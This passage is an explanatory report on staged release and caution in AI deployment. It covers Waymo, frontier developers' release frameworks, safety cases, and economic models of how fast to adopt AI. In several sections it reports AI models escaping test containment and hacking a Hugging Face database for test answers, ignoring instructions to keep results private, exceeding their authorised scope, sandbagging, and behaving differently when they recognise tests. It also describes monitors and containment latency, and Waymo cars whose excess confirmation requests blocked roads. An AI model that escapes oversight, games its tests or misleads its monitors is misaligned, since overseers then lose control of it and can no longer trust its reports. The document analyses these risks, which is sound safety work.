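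In April 2026 Anthropic published another post-mortem, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, about its coding agent. Three changes had lowered quality over several weeks:

- On 4 March, the company reduced the default amount of reasoning to make the agent faster. It reversed this on 7 April.
- On 26 March, it introduced a change meant to delete old reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour. A bug deleted it at every later turn, which made the agent forgetful. Engineers fixed this on 10 April.
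- On 16 April, it added an instruction to write shorter answers, which reduced coding quality. It removed the instruction four days later.

The bug had gone unnoticed in code reviews, automated tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions that a user had left and resumed, so a test with short, continuous sessions would miss it. The three changes also affected different users at different times, which made the complaints look like ordinary variation. After the instruction to give shorter answers went live, a broader set of tests included one that showed a 3% drop. Anthropic promised more gradual releases and longer observation for changes that might reduce the model's ability.

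The retailer should therefore compare results within groups as well as overall. A fault that affects only customers who return to an old claim would barely change the average but would be obvious in a separate count for those customers. The retailer also has to run the canary long enough for such customers to come back.

### Waymo's expansion

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has used staged release for longer than most AI developers. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (2025), by Favarò and colleagues at Waymo, sets out 12 criteria for approving new driving software, including predicted collision risk, performance in simulated emergencies, compliance with traffic rules, and how often the car gets stuck. Because there are several criteria, the software can't pass simply by stopping the car whenever its confidence is low, which would prevent collisions but block the road.

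In a new city, Waymo usually starts with a trained person at the wheel, then carries employees without a driver, and then opens the service to the public. It takes a similar approach to new kinds of road. Employees began riding on Phoenix freeways without a driver in January 2024, and public passengers followed in November 2025. By February 2026, the company was providing over 400,000 rides a week in six US metropolitan areas.

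Waymo reports that over 127 million miles without a human driver, up to September 2025, its cars had 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had in the same places. This evidence comes from the company itself, but it is much stronger than any developer had in 2016. Kalra and Paddock estimated that year that cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they are no deadlier than human drivers. Waymo's total is less than half of that.

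Staged expansion didn't catch every problem with Waymo's cars. In Austin, they illegally passed stopped school buses at least 19 times after the school year began in August 2025, and the company recalled its software in December. A release that went well over the summer would have provided little evidence about how the cars behaved around school buses, so an organisation should check performance again when the season or the type of case changes.

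A Waymo car can also defer to a human when its software has low confidence in how to proceed. It can send a question to a remote assistant, who might confirm that a lane is closed or suggest a route, but the software still does the driving. In February 2026 Waymo told a US senator that about 70 assistants were on duty at any time for a fleet of roughly 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars.

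This ratio works only while questions are rare. If each car asks one question an hour and each answer takes 30 seconds, an assistant has about 21 minutes of work an hour. If each car asks five questions an hour, the assistant has 107 minutes of work an hour, and the queue grows for as long as questions arrive at that rate.

On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco turned off many traffic lights. Waymo's software could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and its cars crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But the cars sometimes asked for confirmation first, and so many asked at once that a backlog formed. Some cars waited in the road and added to the congestion, and Waymo suspended the service. Waymo said it had introduced these requests as a precaution during early deployment, when its fleet was much smaller, and was now revising them.

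## How frontier AI developers decide on release

At its release gate, the retailer counts wrong refund decisions. Developers of *frontier models*, the most capable general AI systems, also have to judge whether a model could help someone cause a disaster, or cause serious damage by acting against its instructions, before either has happened. The uncertainty here is in the developer's judgement of the whole model, not in the model's confidence in a single answer.

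OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets out how the company decides on release, defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A developer can't run trials and count such events, so it tests for capabilities that would make them possible, such as helping a novice create a known biological weapon.

Capability tests are more likely to underestimate a model than to overestimate it, because users may later find better prompts and tools than the testers had. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* therefore treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do.

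### Does any developer require good calibration?

OpenAI's capability thresholds and its criteria for accepting risk don't include a calibration measure such as expected calibration error. Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's published frameworks don't appear to require one either. Under rules like these, a model could be badly overconfident in its everyday answers and still qualify for release.

Developers could also measure how well calibrated their own judgements are. Suppose a developer recorded a 20% chance that each of ten models had a certain dangerous capability. If later evidence showed that about two of them had it, the developer's estimates would look reasonable. But ten models is a small sample, and the developer may never learn whether some of them had the capability if safeguards stop everyone who tries to use it.

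In late 2026 OpenAI proposed a numerical basis for thresholds, though it measures capability. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), the company wants developers to prove that they have adequate safeguards each time a model is about to pass an agreed limit. It would set the limits mainly by *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text:

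perplexity = e^(−average log of the probability given to each actual next token)

A model that always gives the actual next token a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, and lower is better. More accurate probabilities lower perplexity, so it is related to calibration, but it doesn't measure how often the model is right when it reports 90% confidence. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculated its published values with internal code, so outsiders can't verify them.

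### Thresholds, safeguards and who decides

The Preparedness Framework covers three kinds of capability and sets two thresholds for each:

| Capability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Helps people with basic training create known threats | Helps experts develop highly dangerous new threats, or produces a biological threat without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or carries out new kinds of attack, without human guidance |
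| AI self-improvement | Helps each OpenAI researcher as much as a strong mid-career engineer would | Fully automates AI research |

A model that reaches High in biology or cybersecurity needs safeguards against misuse before release, and OpenAI must protect it from theft during development. In cybersecurity, large-scale use inside the company also requires safeguards against the model itself. A model that reaches Critical needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it. In April 2025, OpenAI had not specified those safeguards, and the framework required it to halt development of any such model until it had.

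OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards to require, and the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions and can halt a release. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign for stronger nonprofit control of OpenAI, quotes court testimony from the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed and had asked for more information before other releases.

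OpenAI (2026) published the Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May to explain how it meets newer laws in California and the EU. The framework sets a lower threshold for harm, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident. It also adds two risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. At the highest level of loss-of-control risk, a model could evade human control in ways that monitoring does not reliably detect. OpenAI describes most of its loss-of-control tiers as exploratory.

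Before a release, OpenAI runs automated tests and compares the results with scores it set in advance. A high score doesn't prove that the model has reached a threshold, so the company may then have experts test it further. The final decision is a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. This process is less strict than the retailer's gate, where a 13th error in 400 blocks the release whatever anyone thinks of the assistant.

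Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. The new version relies on published risk reports and safety plans. Anthropic also dropped an earlier pledge to pause development whenever safeguards were inadequate, so it may now continue if it has no significant lead over competitors.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels" for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. When a model reaches one, the company's governance bodies review a *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence that the model is safe enough for a stated use, before allowing external release. For models that could greatly accelerate AI research, this review also covers large-scale internal use.

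All three companies set their own thresholds and decide whether their models have crossed them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, shows that developers' policies also share commitments to avoid underestimating what models can do in tests and to halt development if safeguards don't keep up with their capabilities.

### Acting when a danger can't be ruled out

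In a *precautionary classification*, a developer applies stricter safeguards to a model when it cannot show whether the model has a dangerous capability. Suppose the safeguards cost 1 million and would prevent an expected loss of 100 million if the model has the capability. They are worth adopting if the probability that it does is above 1%, so a developer who is 95% sure that the model lacks the capability should still adopt them.

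Anthropic and OpenAI have used precautionary classification for several models:

| Model | Date | Capability the developer could not rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | Significantly helping people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons |
| ChatGPT agent | July 2025 | Helping novices create known biological or chemical threats |
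| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | Automating large-scale cyberattacks (High) |
| GPT-6 Astra | August 2026 | Finding and exploiting unknown flaws in well-defended systems without guidance (Critical) |

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protection against misuse and theft, although Anthropic had not established that the model needed it. OpenAI did much the same with ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.3-Codex. Between those two releases, OpenAI began planning as though new models could pose a "high" risk, according to *OpenAI*, a short Bloomberg report (Coulton, 2025).

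OpenAI also paused internal activities involving Astra on 7 August 2026 until they met stricter security controls, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. OpenAI still described its evidence as preliminary on 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. After more tests, it concluded in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that the model met the Critical threshold.

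The precaution proved right in this case, and the final classification came 25 days after the pause. But one case isn't enough to show how often such warnings are correct. If a developer never publishes a probability, "cannot rule out" might mean a 2% chance or a 60% chance, and outsiders can't tell whether the developer is applying the same standard to each model.

### The safety margin in the EU code

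The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show how they comply with the AI Act, generally requires this kind of caution. Signatories must define levels of risk, decide which are unacceptable and leave a *safety margin* for uncertainty. The margin has to reflect that a model may improve after the assessment, that testers may have missed some of its abilities, and that safeguards may fail. Developers can also consider how accurate similar past assessments were, which comes close to checking their own calibration.

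Suppose a developer decides that a model needs stricter safeguards if it can break into at least 50% of a set of test networks, and the model breaks into 38%. The testers believe better tools could add 10 points. In earlier assessments, they also underestimated models by up to 5 points. Adding both gives 53%, so the developer should treat the model as over the limit.

The margin serves the same purpose as the retailer's upper confidence bound. The retailer can calculate its bound from checked decisions, but the developer has to estimate most of the margin. A developer eager to release could choose a margin of 5 points instead of 15, which would lower the total to 43% and allow the model to be released. Fixing the margin before the test would make this harder.

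The Frontier Governance Framework publicly describes how OpenAI follows the code. In it, OpenAI commits to "appropriate safety margins" but doesn't specify how large they are. The example given is precautionary classification, which in effect makes the margin wide enough to include the model.

OpenAI also writes down why it considers a model's risks acceptable and which foreseeable changes would invalidate that reasoning. The retailer could do the same, for example by recording that its approval no longer holds if deferrals rise above 3,000 a week.

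### Who received the newest models first

Developers held back or limited several models in 2026, though for different lengths of time and in different ways.

Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos from general release from February to June. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post by Tech Trenches, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing that the company probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by doing so.

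GPT-6 Astra reached the public much faster. OpenAI began giving it to a limited set of organisations on 3 September, two days after classifying it as Critical, and planned to offer it to ChatGPT subscribers over the following days. The public version refuses requests for advanced cyberattacks, so the release limited most people's use of the model more than their access to it. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September with restricted initial access.

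OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit security flaws, more slowly. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that a small group of vetted customers received it on 5 November, and that OpenAI planned to extend it over the following weeks to everyone approved for Daybreak Red, its programme for advanced security work. On the same day, OpenAI opened the previous model, GPT-5.6 Cyber, to all customers in that programme.

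OpenAI said GPT-6 Cyber had helped its staff find 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser and write working attacks for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system used on many servers. Of the Linux flaws, 588 were previously unknown. Giving security researchers a head start allows time for the people who maintain the software to fix such flaws before attackers can find them in the same way.

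OpenAI chose first users who are less likely than others to misuse the model, so they don't work as a canary group. A few weeks without incident would provide little evidence about what criminals would do with it. It would be better to expand access once defenders have made enough progress, such as fixing 90% of the serious flaws found. The plan reported by CNA sets a timetable without any such condition.

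OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra altogether, shelving its planned October release, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) cites this as an example of holding back a model that needs more time to meet the company's safety standards. A limited release wouldn't have solved this problem, because even well-meaning customers can't prevent an agent with access to their systems from going beyond its instructions.

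Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that Anthropic also delayed the full internal deployment of one newer frontier model and recently paused the general release of new models. According to Tech Trenches, the pause lasts until Anthropic improves the classifiers that detect misuse. This condition ties release to a safeguard rather than a date, but Anthropic decides when the classifiers are good enough.

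### Dangers before release

Withholding a model from the public does not prevent it from causing harm inside the company. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) warned that employees could misuse a model, that the model could act against its developers' wishes, and that thieves could steal its weights. METR argued that developers should manage these risks throughout development.

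In July 2026 OpenAI reported two incidents of this kind. According to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*, OpenAI was testing versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model without their usual safeguards. The models escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into a database containing answers to the test at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools. Another unreleased model had ignored an instruction to keep its test results private, found a way onto the internet and posted them publicly.

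Withholding these models from customers would not have protected Hugging Face. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared the situation to a new aeroplane crashing onto bystanders during a test flight.

Another, slower danger comes from developers' increasing use of models to write the code for the next generation. A misaligned model could alter experiments or hide inconvenient results, and people might then trust safety tests that it had helped to falsify.

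### OpenAI's reviews between stages

On 18 November 2026 OpenAI described a three-stage process and said that a model needs a safety review to advance to the next stage:

| Stage | Who uses the model | What OpenAI relies on most |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers, in isolated environments | Containment and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Employees, for practical work | The model's own behaviour, access controls and monitoring |
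| External deployment | Customers and the public | The model's own behaviour and access controls |

OpenAI changes its mix of safeguards as it learns more about a model. During training, it has little evidence that the model will behave as intended, a property known as *alignment*. It therefore trains frontier models without live internet access and behind several barriers, including virtual machines and network controls. It also has teams of its strongest models try to escape, which tests the barriers against the kind of system they have to contain.

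IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that a model may gain access to the internet, internal messages and company code once employees start to use it. OpenAI then has to prevent the model from leaking data or bypassing restrictions while it does useful work. An agent with permission to use the internet might send sensitive data to the wrong place during an ordinary task, which is harder to recognise than an escape from a sealed environment.

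Containment had already failed once since July. On 20 September, a model in training exploited a faulty setting in the system that translates web addresses and gained limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. It has since built a "Control Room" that can stop output from research workloads within 35 seconds of an order.

The 35 seconds begin only when someone gives the order to stop. The monitoring system that OpenAI described in August is designed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. If an alert took the full 30 minutes, the model would have about 50 times as long to act before the alert as after the order. Faster alerts would reduce the harm much more than a faster switch, but neither helps with behaviour the monitors don't notice.

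The process resembles the refund assistant's stages, except that a frontier model may find a way to affect the outside world even in its research stage, whereas the refund assistant has no effect on customers in shadow mode. The developer therefore needs a gate at the start of the first stage as well as between stages. OpenAI now proposes a safety case for the training run as one condition for that first gate.

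### What a safety case has to prove

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to document safety before they continue any large run of *reinforcement learning*, in which a model learns from rewards for its behaviour. The proposed guidelines cover technical safeguards, working practices and how to investigate misaligned behaviour. Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases, but OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because each new level of capability can bring unexpected behaviour, which makes AI models harder to analyse than aircraft.

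An outside assessment that began in November shows what such an argument could look like. Apollo Research, an organisation that studies whether models deceive their developers, is examining four claims about OpenAI's models, which the blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes:

1. Training did not reward models for subverting their developers.
2. Strong tests and deliberate attempts to provoke subversion do not produce it.
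3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. If a model planned subversion, monitors could detect its reasoning.

The third claim depends heavily on the fourth. Suppose monitors examine 10,000 internal tasks and find no subversion. If they would catch 90% of attempts, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about one attempt in 3,000 tasks. If they would catch only 1%, the bound is about one in 33, which is about 90 times higher. The safety case therefore needs evidence about the monitors as well as the model.

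A developer could estimate the detection rate by planting examples of subversion, just as the retailer plants wrong refund proposals. Making the subversion examples realistic is harder than copying a past refund error, because a capable model might use a method its developers haven't thought of.

### A fixed wait before a model helps build the next one

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) proposes US legislation on how AI companies use their own models internally. It would require risk assessments, outside tests and independent evaluators inside the companies. It would also impose a "speed limit" on *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build better systems that then do the same.

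The speed limit would be a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of future frontier models. A government agency could lengthen the wait. Anthropic has begun a voluntary 14-day version for each model that advances the frontier. It has also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to work on safeguards.

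AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that a delay in release should also apply to internal use. A developer that delays only the public release can keep using the model to build its successor. By the time customers receive the model, the company may be using a much stronger one internally, and the tests done for the public release will have covered the older model.

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project have estimated how much time the rules would buy. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives these median delays:

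| Rule | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can automate nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days for each new model | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14 days for each new model | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues in the meantime. All these figures come from a model of future AI progress and are very uncertain. The estimate for the longer wait also assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement.

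If the proposed rule covers only models with "significantly greater" capabilities, a company could make ten small upgrades that never trigger it but add up to a large one. Legislators could prevent this by comparing each upgrade with the last model that completed a waiting period.

The waiting period also needs a defined start. Anthropic counts its 14 days from the end of training, but a company that keeps training the same model might never reach a clear end and could use an early version for research before the waiting period begins. Counting from the first use on practical work would prevent this, though the company would need to record that use.

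Anthropic exempts safety, alignment and security work from its wait, which creates another difficulty. The exemption makes sense because the new model may be the best tool for finding its own flaws, but a better method for catching a model's mistakes could also produce a more capable successor. Anthropic currently decides which projects are exempt, and Tech Trenches objects that outsiders can't check whether the company follows its own rule.

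A fixed wait also ends whether or not the evidence is good. If testers find a serious fault on day 59, a 60-day rule alone would let the company use the model for research two days later. By contrast, a company could rush through the safety review in OpenAI's process in a week. Requiring both a minimum wait and a satisfactory review would avoid both problems, although someone would still have to judge whether the review was satisfactory.

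Lifland would rather limit the computing power that companies use for AI research than make progress depend on safety cases. Computing power is easier to measure than safety, but limiting it would slow careful and careless companies equally.

### When models recognise a test

Every rule based on testing assumes a model behaves much the same in tests as in use. A model that recognises a test may hide an ability or behave better than usual. The Preparedness Framework calls deliberate underperformance *sandbagging*. If testers can't overcome it, the framework lets them use a conservative upper estimate of what the model could have scored.

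Recognizing a test can also make a model behave worse. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports a study of models that often reason about how they are being evaluated. To the researchers' surprise, these models obeyed warnings more often in real use than in similar tests. The researchers found that a model's belief about the purpose of a test could help explain the difference. For example, a model that thinks a test measures persistence might continue despite a warning that it would obey in ordinary work.

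Models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in real use, so the tests helped to compare models. A release threshold also requires calibration, meaning that the rates measured in tests match those in real use. Suppose one model ignores warnings in 8% of test cases and 4% of real ones, while another ignores them in 4% and 2%. The test ranks them correctly, but a limit of 3% on the test result would block the second model even though its real rate is below the limit. If a later model behaved better in tests than in real use, the same limit could let a dangerous model through.

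OpenAI also monitors models in training and real use, and uses AI agents to search for situations in which the models misbehave. Evidence from real use avoids the problem of artificial tests, but it arrives only after the model has access to something it could damage. More realistic tests also help, though newer models may recognize test scenarios that fooled older ones.

### Rules that change and companies that judge themselves

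Critics object that a company can revise its thresholds as its models approach them. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August 2026, while Astra was nearing the Critical threshold. OpenAI did not avoid the Critical label by changing the definition first, but it had not specified the safeguards for Critical models until it had a model that needed them. It then had a commercial interest in choosing safeguards it could implement quickly.

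In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) argues that companies should try imperfect rules early and revise them often, because mature standards could take decades to develop. He suggests that critics look at how often companies revise their rules and whether they list open questions and eventually answer them.

This is a good defence of revisions that reflect new evidence, but not of weakening a rule because the next model would break it. For others to tell the difference, a company would have to publish each version of its rules with the date and reasons, and judge models already in testing by the version in force when testing began.

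Self-assessment raises a similar concern, because the people who decide whether a model is safe work for the company that will profit from it. Zvi argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that even a legal duty to publish risk reports may achieve little, because a company that wanted to could satisfy the wording without addressing the danger. He does value the existing reports from Anthropic and OpenAI, which have revealed problems embarrassing to the companies.

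Developers have responded by giving outsiders access. OpenAI has let external groups test models with and without safeguards, and some of these groups have read the models' reasoning. On 16 November it signed agreements for METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire to work inside the company. Apollo's team of six will spend four months there and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it may not ask for a finding to be removed merely because it is unfavourable.

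Zvi considers the four groups well chosen but points out that OpenAI had promised evaluators the same access as employees. Apollo instead has to rely on selected models and records. It also can't publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. This gives readers some protection against a misleadingly clean report, but Apollo can investigate only what it knows to ask for.

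Investors and courts can provide another check. Tech Trenches argues that nobody outside Anthropic can verify its training delay, because the company set both the original date and the new one. It also notes that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its stock market listing, where a false statement could have legal consequences. The disclosure makes it more likely that the delay was real, but it doesn't show what the company did with the extra time.

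### Governments as gatekeepers

A government could take the decision away from the companies. According to AI Futures Notes, the United States has already used export controls to delay the deployment of the model Claude Fable. Amodei wants the government to be able to block public releases, training and internal use when they pose an unacceptable risk. He would require a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions.

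Officials with the power to block a release could also influence who receives a model first. They might favour hospitals and power companies that need to repair their systems, or their own military and politically connected firms. Published criteria would make favouritism easier to spot, but security agencies may have valid reasons to keep some of the evidence secret.

Lifland doubts that any process can avoid disputed judgements while the science of AI risk is so immature. He still supports giving the government this power because he trusts companies even less to weigh the public's interests against their own. OpenAI's proposal for shared limits left open how to enforce them and what role governments would have.

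## What caution costs in speed and usefulness

Caution with an AI system has three main drawbacks. When the system abstains, somebody goes without an answer. When it defers, a reviewer has to spend time on the answer. When an organisation delays release to run more tests, everyone waits for the benefits of a system that may already be good enough. Reducing one drawback usually makes another worse or lets more errors through.

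### How the costs trade off

In the earlier example of product questions, a wrong answer counts as a loss of 10, "I don't know" as a loss of 1 and a human answer as a loss of at least 6. Suppose the assistant is 70% sure of its answers to 1,000 such questions a week. The expected loss is 3,000 if it answers them all, 1,000 if it abstains and at least 6,000 if it passes them to staff. At six minutes a question, staff would also spend 100 hours a week answering them.

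The cost of 1 that makes abstaining look cheapest may be too low, because customers who leave without an answer seldom complain. If one in ten of them would have made a purchase worth 60 in profit, each unanswered question costs 6, the same as a human answer.

Abstention can also remove a lot of useful output. On FinCutBench, the test about recent financial events, letting GPT-6 Astra say "I don't know" eliminated about 46 wrong answers and about 50 right ones per 100 questions, though some of the right ones were lucky guesses.

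Delaying a release to reduce deferrals can cost more than it saves. Suppose a retailer's refund assistant defers 3,000 requests a week, and six more weeks of development would let it handle 500 of them with 97% accuracy. At a saving of 5 per request, the improvement would be worth 50,000 over the remaining 20 weeks of a half-year. But if the current version can already save 35,000 a week, holding it back for six weeks would lose 210,000. The retailer does better to release it now, accept more deferrals, and install the improved version when it is ready.

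A retailer that tests less has fewer checked decisions, so it may have to defer more requests to humans to stay within its error limit.

### The refund assistant over 26 weeks

Now suppose the retailer doesn't know how good the assistant is. There is an 80% chance that it gets 3% of its 7,000 unaided decisions a week wrong, and a 20% chance that it gets 15% wrong. A reviewer's decision costs 8, so each decision the assistant makes instead gains 5 in the good case and loses 7 in the bad one. The average gain per decision is 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 7 = 2.6.

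The retailer compares three plans, each of which reveals the true error rate and ends in withdrawal if the rate is 15%:

- **Test for eight weeks, then release.** The assistant decides nothing during the test, then works for 18 weeks if it is good. The expected gain is 18 × 7,000 × 5 × 0.8 = 504,000.
- **Release to 10% for two weeks, then to everyone.** The first 1,400 decisions gain 2.6 each, or 3,640. The remaining 24 weeks gain 24 × 7,000 × 5 × 0.8 = 672,000.
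- **Release to everyone at once.** The first two weeks bring 14,000 decisions and a gain of 36,400, followed by the same 672,000.

The table also shows what happens if the bad case loses 40 per decision, as it would with an error rate of 48%.

| Plan | Bad case loses 7 | Bad case loses 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of testing | 504,000 | 504,000 |
| Two weeks at 10% | About 675,600 | 666,400 |
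| Full release at once | 708,400 | 616,000 |

Staging is better than immediate release if the bad case loses more than 20 per decision. The eight-week test is better than the small release only if that loss is above 620 per decision, which is impossible when a wrong refund costs 100. The eight-week test could make sense for a system whose mistakes injure people.

These figures assume that a small release reveals the error rate as quickly as a full one, which is reasonable here because 100 checked decisions would contain about 3 errors in the good case and 15 in the bad one. They also assume that withdrawal is free, but the retailer would have to rehire any reviewers it had dismissed after a full release. If withdrawing the full release costs 163,800 more than withdrawing the small one, immediate release loses its advantage even when the bad case loses only 7.

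If shadow mode revealed as much as live use, two weeks of it would yield 672,000 no matter how much the bad case loses. This is slightly less than the small release yields when the bad case loses 7, and 5,600 more when it loses 40. So when mistakes are serious, the only reason to run a live trial is to learn what shadow mode can't show. Economists who have modelled AI adoption disagree largely because they make different assumptions about whether people can learn about harm without using the technology.

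### Slow adoption when harm may be permanent

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, argue for going slowly. In their model, each sector of the economy chooses between an old technology and a new one that improves faster. The new technology may lead to a disaster, after which some sectors can't switch back. Society learns by waiting, since each year without a disaster makes a disaster less likely. If the initial probability of a disaster is 20% and it would take 20 years to arrive on average, 20 years without one lower the probability to about 8%.

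A sector should switch when

extra output per year > μ × λ × η × loss if stuck.

Here μ is the current probability that the technology is disastrous, λ is the yearly rate at which the disaster would then arrive, and η is the chance that the sector can't switch back. The loss includes future damage and the output the old technology would have produced.

In one numerical example, damages are one to five times a sector's output, and half the sectors that use the new technology get stuck with it. On the best path, full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, and almost 60 years if it grows 1.8 points faster. Faster growth justifies slower adoption because a more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it. Faster growth also makes the distant future more valuable, so a short delay matters less by comparison.

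These long waits depend partly on the assumption that the new technology starts out no more productive than the old one. With the slower growth rate, it is only about 6% better after ten years. By the formula, even the least dangerous sector would wait about 18 years to adopt it. A large immediate gain would justify much earlier adoption, and a good refund assistant saves money from its first day. Acemoglu and Lensman warn that their conclusions depend on such assumptions and that experiments in a few sectors may be worthwhile if early use helps people learn.

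In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, private firms adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. A tax that is the same for every sector can slow them down, but it can't change which sectors adopt first. So Acemoglu and Lensman also consider keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen, while leaving the others free to use it.

### Learning about harm through use

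*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) assumes instead that people discover harms only by using AI. In the first of the model's two periods, a planner chooses what share of possible uses to allow. If the AI is harmful, the chance of finding out equals that share, so the planner is certain to find out only by allowing every use.

With the refund numbers, the benefit b is 5 per decision and the damage d in the bad case is 12, which leaves a net loss of 7. If the retailer could learn nothing, using the assistant would pay only when the probability μ of the bad case is below 5/12, or 42%. If it can learn from use and withdraw the assistant, full release is worth

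(b − μd) + (1 − μ)b

when both periods count equally. The first term is the expected result of trying the assistant, and the second is the benefit of keeping it if it proves good. The sum is positive until μ reaches 59%. Over the retailer's 26 weeks, in which 24 weeks follow a two-week trial, trying the assistant beats never using it until μ reaches about 90%.

The best first step depends on whether the planner can undo adoption. If μ is 20% and the bad case loses 20 per decision, the best first step is full use when adoption is reversible, but only half of all uses when it isn't. Gans compares the best pace in both situations with the pace when no learning is possible. An "optimist" here is a planner who would adopt AI even without further information.

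| How people learn | If adoption is reversible | If adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Through use | Faster | Slower for an optimist, faster or unchanged for a pessimist |
| In a laboratory, over time | No change | Slower for an optimist, no change for a pessimist |

Gans's assumption about discovery is too pessimistic for the refund assistant. Under that assumption, a 10% release has only a 10% chance of revealing a harmful system, whereas checking 100 decisions would almost always distinguish a 3% error rate from a 15% one. The assumption fits better when harm comes from how people respond to widespread use. Gans's examples are students who lose motivation because AI can do their assignments, and a social media algorithm that seems harmless at first but gradually changes behaviour.

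*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines learning from use and from the passage of time. According to the paper, some side effects may appear only after a technology has been widely used for long enough. A long trial with few users or a short trial with many would miss such effects.

Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend that the regulator cap the scale of use at the level it would choose based on what it knows, and adjust the cap as evidence comes in. A company with worrying private information can still expand more slowly. They prove that this policy gives the best guaranteed result whatever the company has learned, as long as the company knows at least as much as the regulator and is more eager than society to expand. For the retailer, the equivalent is to raise the limit from 500 requests to 2,000 when the audits support it, rather than on a date fixed in advance.

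### Testing, liability and approval

A developer that expects to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to test before release. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) study a developer that chooses how novel to make its algorithm, where more novelty makes the harm more uncertain. They find that requiring approval before release isn't enough, because the developer still has an incentive to build algorithms that are too risky. Full liability would remove that incentive, but a company's losses are usually limited to what it owns. Even with that limit, combining mandatory tests with liability comes close to the best outcome when tests are inexpensive.

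Under the same title, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) reached a different result with a changed model. In the new model, developers are more optimistic than society about harm, and the regulator can't observe their beliefs. Suppose an algorithm could cause damage of 100 million. A developer who puts the chance at 1% expects to pay 1 million, while society's estimate of 10% implies an expected payment of 10 million. Liability is then too weak a deterrent, however much the developer can afford to pay. A tax adjusted for each developer's stated beliefs doesn't work either, because developers can pay less by pretending to be pessimistic.

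The 2026 paper proposes a two-stage rule. If the expected harm is low enough, the regulator allows immediate release. Otherwise, the regulator limits use to a test group, then either approves wider release or orders withdrawal. In this model, a small test can be quite informative. For example, if certainty requires 1,000 users, a test with 250 might give an even chance of learning the answer.

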